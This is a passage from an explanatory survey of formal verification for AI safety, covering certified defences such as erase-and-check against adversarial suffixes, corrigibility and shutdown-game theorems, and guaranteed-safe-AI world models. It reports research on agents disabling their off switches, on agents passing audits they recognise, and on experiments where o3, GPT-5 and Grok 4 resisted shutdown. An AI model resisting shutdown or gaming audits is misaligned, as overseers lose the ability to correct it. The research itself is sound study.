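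Zhang and colleagues also report results for the whole of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. On the larger version they certified 41.1 per cent of their queries, although a search found no counterexample for 90.9 per cent. Each sample took about 45 minutes. These results are not complete proofs, because to follow the calculation through many layers the method replaces it with a simpler one, estimates the resulting error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Attacks on 450 test cases found no counterexample, which is good evidence, but like any testing they could have missed one.

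An owner can prove a theorem about a language model of any size by putting a simple procedure around it. In 2024 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed *erase-and-check*, which protects a filter for harmful requests against attackers who add meaningless text to get past it. If an attacker may add up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end, the procedure runs the filter on the full request and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing 1 to 20 tokens from the end. It refuses the request if the filter flags any version. One of the versions is the original request without the added text, so the attack fails if the filter would have flagged the original.

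The proof takes two sentences and doesn't depend on how the filter works. But it doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their original form. The procedure also needs much more computation if the attacker can insert text anywhere. With three extra tokens in a 100-token request, it has to check more than 166,000 versions. Ladner and Althoff (2026) also observe in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that certified defences of this kind scale poorly.

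### Proofs about what happens inside

To tell whether a purchasing agent accepts its spending limit or would get around it if it could, we may need a theorem about the network's internal workings. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study these workings, mostly by looking at what the network does on particular inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested one such finding, by earlier researchers, that two attention heads (small components) in GPT-2's first layer both seemed to detect repeated names. For each of 60 sentences, they tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same word throughout a tiny region. They succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other. These proofs cover just the first layer and don't rely on sampled error estimates.

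Another common method is to train a simpler network to imitate one part of a language model, then check which of the simpler network's *features* (internal signals with human-readable labels) are active. Ladner and Althoff show how this can mislead a safety auditor. In their example, the active features for a request are about cultivating a pathogen, but when the request is reworded slightly without changing its meaning, the active features are about workplace culture.

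They then used a verifier to bound the difference between the imitation and the real layer over a whole region of inputs. For one layer of GPT-2, a form of certified training reduced this bound by about 90 per cent. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to small changes. Replacing a single word with a synonym changes its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of sentences.

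Ladner and Althoff hope to verify a whole model by combining proofs about its layers. This would require every possible output of one layer to lie inside the region verified for the next. At the layer they studied most closely, the verified region was about five times too small. Even a faithful imitation could lack a feature for the dangerous thing an auditor is looking for.

#### Turning explanations into shorter proofs

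Understanding how a network works should help researchers shorten a proof about it. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. When the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can find a network's exact accuracy by trying them all.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it. One can check how much more attention the network gives each number than each smaller one, check that it copies each number correctly, and combine the results for the worst case. This requires thousands of comparisons instead of millions of runs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and found that the shorter ones required more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations of how it works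 led to better guarantees.

The shortest proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks actually had. A trained network contains small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't check them one by one has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues regard this build-up of error as a major obstacle for larger models.

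Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn to combine permutations. Their proofs ran about three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. For these tasks, a mathematician can define the right answer exactly and a computer can try every input, but neither is possible for a language model.

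#### Arguments that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is looking for something weaker than proof. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed *heuristic arguments*, in which quantities are assumed to be unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, if two filters each miss one harmful order in 1,000, the heuristic estimate is that one harmful order in a million gets past both. If someone then notices that the filters fail on the same kinds of orders, the estimate goes up. A proof never needs this sort of revision, but it has to account for irregularities that usually cancel out, which a heuristic argument can ignore.

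ARC hopes to use such arguments to estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in tests. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried several methods of estimating the chance of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, using language models with one, two and four layers. All the main methods beat ordinary sampling. Those that concentrated on inputs likely to produce the rare output were the most accurate, ahead of those that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

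In 2025 Neyman stated a conjecture about explaining the behaviour of reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. For a random circuit, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should produce an output that also ends in n zeros, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectures that a fast verifier exists that would accept a short explanation for every circuit where none do, but would accept no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits.

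This verifier would be complete but not sound, the reverse of most verifiers. It would accept every circuit that has the property, but it might also accept some that lack it. An owner could rely on it if unsafe networks resembled random circuits. That is doubtful for a network trained to pass its tests, and even more doubtful for one that another AI designed to fool the verifier.

The work is at an early stage. In 2026 ARC published a collection of networks that researchers had not yet fully explained, all with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

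### From stable answers to intended goals

Mistral Large 4, a language model whose weights anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. The companies that make the strongest models don't say how large those models are. Faster computers alone are unlikely to close the gap, since each additional undecided unit can double the work.

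Even if verifiers could handle such models, robustness would be the wrong property for an owner who cares about goals, because it mostly compares a network's outputs with its own outputs on similar inputs. A network that mistakes every stop sign for a speed limit sign can be robust. So can a purchasing agent that secretly favours one supplier. Because the agent ignores prices, a verifier might prove that it picks the same supplier for every price list within 1 per cent of today's.

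One set of problems in the 2026 competition is closer to a rule an owner might have. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks, so the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise such questions, and another to recognise medical questions. For each question they generated paraphrases, turned them into lists of numbers and drew a box around the results. The property to be proved is that the classifier recognises every point in the box. This was true for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and false for the rest, although some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

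Where the property is true, it applies to a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not to the language model that turned the sentence into numbers or the chatbot that has to answer honestly once the classifier has recognised the question.

An agent also runs its network repeatedly, and each action affects its later inputs. A theorem about one run covers only one step, for inputs near those chosen in advance. The purchasing agent may run its network thousands of times a day on emails that nobody has written yet. Its 100-pound limit holds on every run because the proof of that limit makes no assumptions about the network.

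## Can it be proved that an AI will accept shutdown and correction?

Researchers have proved that some idealised agents would accept shutdown. Their proofs assume that the designer knows exactly what the agent is maximising, and nobody knows this about a trained language model.

*Corrigibility* is the disposition to accept shutdown and correction by the owner. It is a much narrower property than pursuing the owner's goals, since it doesn't require anyone to define a good order of office supplies. It also lets the owner repair other mistakes. A Gödel machine whose utility function counts parcels would reject a better function, but the owner of a corrigible agent can stop it and correct the function.

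In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out what a corrigible agent should do:

- shut down when the principal presses the shutdown button;
- never prevent the principal from pressing it;
- never press it itself, or cause someone else to;
- build only successors that also accept shutdown;
- otherwise pursue its goal as well as it can.

Without the last requirement, a program that does nothing would qualify.

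### Why a fixed goal works against the off switch

Suppose an agent is certain that completing its order is worth 10 and that being shut down is worth 0. It expects the principal to press the button with probability 0.2. Its options are then worth:

> Leave the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
>
> Disable the button: 10

An agent that gets a reward of 10 for continuing its task and less for being shut down disables its shutdown button, even if it places no value on survival. Rewarding it for shutdown doesn't solve the problem. If shutdown is worth 12, the agent gains by pressing the button itself. If shutdown is also worth exactly 10, the agent is indifferent, and a tiny change in either value makes it seek shutdown or resist it.

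In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version. He assumed, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Such an agent reliably prevents shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and reliably causes shutdown if it prefers the outcome of being shut down.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem leaves out the principal's request to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences may want to continue when nobody objects and to stop when someone asks. The request is also evidence that continuing would go badly. This objection is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction about every AI system, but a principal who wants a proof would then have to prove that the agent cares about such requests.

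### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The setup is a simple relative of the assistance game. The agent is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

Suppose the purchasing agent thinks an order is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6:

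- Placing the order at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the human will stop a bad order.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

But the human may decide wrongly. If this happens with probability q, waiting is worth 5 − 8q, so the agent waits only if q is below 37.5 per cent. If the agent then learns more and becomes 99 per cent sure that the order is good, placing it at once is worth 9.84 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 9.96q, so the agent waits only if q is below about 0.6 per cent. An agent that is certain the order is good waits only if the human never makes a mistake.

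Sometimes the agent should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether the agent defers likewise depends on how much it trusts its own judgement compared with the human's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, the agent will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

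The agent's confidence can also be misplaced. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists ways deference can fail, including a wrong starting assumption about what the human wants and access to other sources of information. For example, an agent that reads the human's emails may become sure enough of what they want to stop asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a result by Garber and colleagues that even an agent with the right goal may resist if it knows something the human doesn't. The agent might know that a supplier is about to raise its prices, and expect the uninformed human to cancel a good order.

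### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes this dependence on the agent's opinion of the human. In his version of the game, the agent and the human may each see only part of the situation. The agent can send a message, and then it acts, switches itself off or waits for approval. It has five separate utility functions:

| Priority | What the utility measures | Score |
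|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | 0 if the agent's move doesn't change the chance that the switch works, otherwise negative, down to −1 |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if the move leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise negative, down to −1 |
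| 5 | Usefulness at the task | Between −B and B |

The agent maximises the weighted total α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights are positive, each is larger than the next, and they satisfy three further conditions:

> α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
>
> α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
>
> α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here c is the negative score closest to zero that the low-impact utility can give. If B = 1 and c = −1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet every condition. Waiting then scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, and acting without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so no task is valuable enough to make the agent act without approval.

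Nayebi proves that under these conditions every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, says only true things and minimizes its impact. Within those limits, the policy does the task as well as possible. The theorem holds regardless of what each side knows or how badly the human decides, because the agent gets its deference score for its own move.

An agent with strict priorities might spend all its effort on tiny improvements in its top priority and never start the task. This design avoids that because the deference score reaches its maximum as soon as the agent waits.

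Much of the result follows directly from the definitions. The agent waits because the first utility rewards waiting. It then shuts down because, under the rules of the game, a "no" from the human switches it off automatically, and it has no option to continue. It also asks before every action, so a purchasing agent of this kind would need approval for every purchase, even a packet of envelopes.

A corrigible agent can still do harm. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything, including harmful actions. He proves that the expected benefit is at least zero if the human refuses whenever acting looks worse than stopping, and if stopping does no harm on average.

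Nayebi also proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward can't be corrigible in every environment. His proof uses an action that permanently replaces all the agent's rewards with a higher constant. He thinks his five utilities avoid this problem because the safety utilities always outweigh the task. But their weighted total is also a single stream of reward, and an agent maximising it would gain from the same action. His positive theorems hold because he assumes the rewards are fixed, so no action can replace them.

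### How errors weaken the guarantee

A trained agent would have to learn these utilities and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi allows for two kinds of error. The model error, ε_model, is the largest difference between the learned total utility and the true one in any situation. The planning error, ε_plan, is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible score. For a single decision, he proves that

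> P(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Failure means the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has more impact than necessary. The Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. With the weights above, they are 1, 3 and 1, so if both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 12 per cent.

The paper's abstract describes the model error as a mean squared error, which is an average, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error. A model with a tiny average error could still be wrong about the one situation in which the principal needs to shut it down.

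#### More than one step

For an agent that makes T decisions in a row, the bound gets much weaker. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The bound then includes the factor

> 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

This factor is smallest when γ is close to 1. But the theorem also requires each safety margin to be more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Otherwise, later rewards could make up for a violation now. Nayebi writes that a designer can choose weights that meet this requirement only if γ is below 1/2, or below 1/3 when c = −1.

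The true limit on γ is even lower. Δ₃ is never more than α₄, and the weights always sum to more than 4α₄, so γ has to be below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead, since a reward two steps away counts for less than an eightieth of its value. The factor in the bound is then more than 91 for three decisions and more than 400 million for ten. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but he doesn't work out how to do this without also shrinking the margins.

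The theorem's guarantee of benefit over many steps has a similar problem. It requires the task to be worth at least B on average at every step, but B is the maximum. Even if every step reaches it, the formula leaves no room for error.

These weak bounds don't show that such an agent would misbehave. With no errors, the failure probability is zero for any number of steps, as long as the margins are large enough. The theorem also covers successors, but only if each one inherits the same five utilities.

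### Checking an agent after tampering

An attacker might overwrite the agent's utilities, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, like the proofs for other rules about behaviour.

He therefore limits the question to whether the agent will violate corrigibility within H steps. He calls this feasible, meaning that a test using random samples can determine it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The test runs the agent many times in a simulator, adds random noise to the results to protect private data, and estimates how often violations occur. If the estimate is below one quarter, the test classifies the agent as safe.

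But Nayebi defines "safe" as a violation probability of exactly zero. An agent that violates corrigibility in 10 per cent of runs would usually pass his test.

Lowering the threshold helps, but it can't turn the test into a proof. Consider an agent that guesses a random solution to a 3-SAT puzzle and disables its off switch only if the guess is right. The agent disables the switch about once in a trillion runs if the puzzle has 40 variables and one solution, and never if it has no solution. A fast test that could always tell these cases apart would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

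The sampling test can still give a useful statistical guarantee. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violations, an owner can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below about one in 1,000. An agent that does thousands of such runs a day could still commit several violations daily.

A short horizon also misses anything the agent does later. An agent that behaves well for H steps and disables its off switch on the next one counts as safe by this definition. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi recommended repeating the audits. This helps if each audit starts from the agent's current state and the agent behaves the same way in the simulator as in real use. An agent that can recognise an audit could pass all of them and still disable its off switch in real use.

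### From an ideal agent to a language model

The theorem would apply to a language model only if the model chose its actions by nearly maximising the five-part total, and if someone defined truth and low impact for everything it might say or do. In the theorem, the agent's messages belong to a small formal language in which every statement has an exact truth condition, unlike an email that calls a supplier "reliable".

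Nayebi suggests substitutes that developers could measure. For example, they could measure deference by the probability that the model produces a stop signal, and truthfulness by checks against retrieved facts. He doesn't report any experiments with these substitutes. The 2025 abstract called the framework "implementable", but the February 2026 version calls it a "complete formal solution". That version adds that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and leaves learning the utilities to future work.

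*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends strict priorities for the shutdown problem, but finds that learning a utility with such priorities from examples of human preferences is problematic even if the human is perfectly rational. People want the agent to shut down in some situations and carry on in others, and a model that learns one overall value for shutdown will follow whichever preference is more common in the data.

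Researchers also disagree about what ordinary training produces. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that trained agents usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the off-switch game gives them little reason to defer. It also reports Paul Christiano's opposing view that training could make corrigibility self-reinforcing. According to the paper, no result settles the question.

#### Other designs and tests

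Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they gain nothing by delaying shutdown. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way to collect coins in a grid world. The agents became nearly as good as possible at collecting coins in whatever time they had, and chose between the available run lengths almost at random. Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful, because they choose this way even when a longer run would bring in far more coins.

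*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more serious objection to a guarantee. Such an agent may not be corrigible, because it treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain. The paper proposes a way to convert any goal into a corrigible one, and tests it in grid worlds and by prompting language models.

In tests, whether language models resist shutdown depends heavily on their instructions. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority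 over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to shut themselves down.

Those models are now several generations old, and the tasks were harmless. The results also don't show whether a model would accept shutdown when it had more to lose, or when it didn't suspect a test. To make shutdown tests harder to recognize, *ShutdownMod* (2026) builds them from existing records of an agent's work.

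#### A stop button that needs no cooperation

Engineers can prove a narrower claim about a deployed system without knowing its model's goals. Suppose the principal's stop button sets a flag that only the principal can clear. The payment code checks the flag and makes the payment in one uninterrupted step, and it blocks every payment while the flag is set. Engineers can then prove by a short induction that, after the principal presses the button, no payment goes through until the principal clears the flag, whatever the neural network outputs.

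This proof is about the payment code, so it doesn't show that the agent accepts being stopped. The agent could still send emails after the principal presses the button, or persuade the principal beforehand not to press it.

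## Does a proof still hold once the system acts in the physical world?

Engineers can prove that a stop button blocks every payment because all payments pass through a few lines of code. It is harder to prove how a power grid will behave, because that also depends on weather, machinery and people. A proof can still cover such a system, but it holds only to the extent that the world behaves like the mathematical model in the proof. Researchers disagree about how closely the two match.

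### Checking the plan instead of the AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods that leave the AI model itself unproved. The model can be a neural network that nobody understands. It suggests a plan, or a controller (a program that operates a machine), and the suggestion takes effect only if it passes a check. The check has three parts:

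- The *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the plan meets the specification in the world model.

Describing the world may be easier than proving something about the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a description of the world may likewise be simpler than the network that acts in it.

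Suppose an AI schedules the power stations on a small grid for the next half-hour. Each station can supply 600 megawatts. In the world model, demand can be anything up to 1,000 megawatts, and each running station has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down, independently of the others. The specification requires the probability of a shortage to be at most one in 100,000.

The AI first suggests running two stations, which is the cheapest option. If either breaks down, the other can't meet a demand of 1,000 megawatts, so the probability of a shortage could be as high as 1 − 0.999², or about one in 500. The verifier rejects the plan. The AI then suggests running three stations. Any two of them can meet the whole demand, so a shortage requires at least two breakdowns. The probability of that is

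> 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or three in a million. The verifier accepts the plan, and the operator starts the stations.

The model assigns a probability to breakdowns but only a range to demand, and the plan has to work for every value in that range. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour, because they doubt that a model of people could be both accurate and simple enough to understand. The operator doesn't need to predict when customers will switch on their kettles, as long as total demand stays within the range.

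In the paper's formal definition, a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each situation and action. For each plan and world model, the specification defines a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of harm. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the plan passes if the result falls within the permitted range.

The guarantee is about the plan, so it doesn't show that the AI is pursuing the operator's goals. The method also works only if every AI action that could cause harm goes through the check.

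### When the world model is wrong

Suppose all three stations get their gas from one pipeline that the world model leaves out, and this pipeline has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any half-hour. The probability of a shortage is then at least one in 10,000, which is ten times the permitted limit and more than 30 times the figure the verifier calculated. The calculation and the proof are still correct, but only for a grid without that pipeline.

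Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. Suppose a plan provably meets its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The plan then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step is half an hour and ε is one in 10,000, the bound is 99.5 per cent for a day but only 17 per cent for a year. A 99 per cent guarantee over a year would require an ε of about one in 1.7 million. The real grid may do much better than these bounds, because many errors in a model do no harm.

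Nobody can prove what ε is, so the operator has to estimate it from experience, and the AI's own choices can make that experience misleading. Suppose the model lists a power line at twice its real capacity, and nobody has noticed because human schedulers rarely used the line. An AI that searches thousands of schedules for the cheapest one that passes will tend to pick schedules that rely on this line, because the model makes them look cheap and safe. It can do this without bad intentions, and an AI that did want to cause harm could look for such mistakes deliberately.

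People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. To show the limits of road tests, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A world model based on the same traffic would have the same problem.

Their remedies include a monitor that checks whether events still fit the world model while the system runs. If they don't, the monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted backup, because just switching the AI off could be dangerous, for example in a moving car. The operator can also approve each plan for only a short period and then require a new check. These measures work best when errors show up gradually. But if the pipeline fails, all three stations stop at once, along with any backup that needs the same gas.

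### Certificates for systems that keep running

Some controllers act many times a second, so checking each action separately may be too slow. Engineers can instead prove in advance that a controller will always keep the system safe. One method uses a *barrier function*, which is the physical counterpart of the invariant in the payment code. It assigns a number B(x) to each state x of the system and has to meet three conditions:

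1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
2. B(x) > 0 in every dangerous state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next step, whatever disturbance the world model allows.

The system starts with B at or below zero and B can never rise above zero, so the system never reaches a dangerous state.

For example, the British grid has to keep its frequency close to 50 hertz. Let x be the difference from 50. Suppose the controller halves this difference every second, after which changes in supply and demand add a disturbance w:

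> next x = 0.5x + w, where −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1.

The frequency starts within 0.1 hertz of its target, and a difference of more than 0.5 hertz is dangerous. The function B(x) = |x| − 0.2 meets all three conditions:

- At the start, |x| is at most 0.1, so B is at most −0.1.
- In a dangerous state, |x| is more than 0.5, so B is more than 0.3.
- If |x| is at most 0.2, then after the next step it is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so B is still at most 0.

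The frequency therefore always stays within 0.2 hertz of its target, whatever the sequence of disturbances.

If real disturbances can reach 0.3 hertz, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer guarantees that the grid is safe. Three such disturbances in a row would move x from 0 to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, which is dangerous. No barrier function exists for that system, so a verifier given the correct range of disturbances would not have approved the controller.

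People usually can't find a barrier function by hand when the controller is a neural network. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), suggests training an AI to find one. A barrier function can itself be a neural network. The verifier then has to confirm the three conditions for every state, for instance with bound propagation.

#### Certificates for probabilities

Other certificates limit the probability of danger instead of ruling it out. Suppose a reserve battery gains one unit of charge each hour with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3. Let V(n) = (1/2)ⁿ when the battery holds n units, so V is 1 when the battery is empty. After an hour, the expected value of V is

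> 2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ,

which is the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never increases a *supermartingale*. If it is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. A battery that starts with 20 units therefore has less than a one in a million chance of ever running out.

This result assumes that the battery can store any amount of charge. A battery that holds at most 20 units, and wastes any surplus, is certain to run out eventually, after about 700 years on average. Its chance of running out in the first month alone is about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times the certified limit on its chance of ever running out.

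### How detailed the model has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
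| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated tests that adapt to find failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The purchasing agent's spending limit comes close to the highest level for world models, because it holds for every sequence of proposed purchases. Physical systems usually need a world model, and a designer can make some parts of it more exact than others. A self-driving car might have a precise model of its own brakes and a rough one of other drivers.

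People can write the world model by hand when the surroundings are simple or controlled, as they have for some aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write it as a program that experts can read. Another option is to train a network to estimate how likely each of many theories is, given the data. Many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations, but with these estimates the verifier can take into account that a plan is dangerous under one of several theories that fit the data.

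Nondeterminism can also make useful plans impossible to verify. If the car's world model allows pedestrians to do anything physically possible, including jumping in front of the car, the only plan that passes verification may be to stay parked. If the model excludes such jumps, the guarantee doesn't cover them. A grid operator can allow for all plausible demand because the range is fairly narrow. But someone who reads an email from an AI might do almost anything next, so a verifier would have to block every email or rely on assumptions about readers.

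### The dispute over physical guarantees

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who both later worked on the guaranteed safe AI paper, made the stronger claim in 2023 that building AI systems to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on their work, Tegmark (2023) said that merely trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. He wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", because no amount of intelligence would let the adversary break those laws.

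Dalrymple and colleagues describe some of the devices that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, including a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens and an AI chip that works only in a particular place or for a limited time. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with simple components that have proofs based on physics, and build larger systems from them. They want to start at this level because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

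Tegmark and Omohundro give a good reason to want a proof, but their reason doesn't show that anyone can find one. A superintelligent adversary would also look for places where the real device differs from the proof's model of it, so a more capable adversary requires a more accurate model.

#### Proofs about symbols

Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers used formal verification to check the Perseverance rover's landing software for internal faults before it landed on Mars in 2021. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a bad transistor wouldn't make the computer fail.

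The critics also think that the most serious dangers are the hardest to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple bacterium, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would have to start from more detailed measurements of a particular body than anyone can take.

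Another objection is that the physical machine may not match the design in the proof. A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser without being able to tell whether the synthesiser on the bench matches that design. The proof would still be valid if the machine had a hidden change to one circuit. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware, so they have even less reason to believe the proof is about the system that answers them.

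#### How much of the proposal survives

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that this criticism applies to the boldest claims but not to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows for uncertainty and includes much narrower properties. For example, engineers could require a DNA synthesiser to refuse any order that matches a list of known pathogens, such as smallpox. A program can check for a match by comparing sequences of letters, without simulating a patient.

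This is a good answer for known pathogens. In the paper's more ambitious example, an AI uses a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. That would cover new pathogens, which a list would miss, but it requires biological knowledge that the critics say nobody has.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply, in part, that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and outsiders can then challenge an assumption before it causes harm. But a proof covers only what somebody put in the model, so it can miss the shared pipeline, which a test on the real grid would include even if nobody had remembered it.

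Some proponents of formal verification also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out plans complicated enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build accurate models of the world. This argument is weaker, because an AI needs to find only one harmful plan that works, while a guarantee of safety has to account for every way the AI could cause harm. An AI could also adjust its plan as it went along, without being able to predict the outcome in advance.

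Imperfect models can still help engineers make bridges much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this with estimates and safety margins, without proving that any particular bridge would stand. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because a hostile AI would search for weak points, unlike wind and water.

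The critics expected AI to help much more with finding proofs than with building models. AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, as Claude's no-crash theorems show, but a proof about a grid doesn't reveal that the model of the grid leaves out a pipeline.

#### Later positions

Some supporters have since put more emphasis on software. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), a second talk with the same title, presented *vericoding*, in which a neural network writes a program and a proof that it is correct. People then use the program instead of the network. The reported success rates were 82 per cent in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The critics' main objection applies less to vericoding because a program consists of symbols. But vericoding can replace a neural network only where someone can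 specify the task and an ordinary program can do it.

Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, now treats some of the critics' objections as research problems. She writes that people who didn't produce a proof need a good reason to believe it is about the system in question, and she hopes cryptography and secure hardware can provide that reason. For scientific models where causes are uncertain, such as models of epidemics or the climate, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a significant concession, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still make wrong predictions.

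### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to use a "gatekeeper AI" for tasks such as optimising energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications networks. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on the applications part of the programme.

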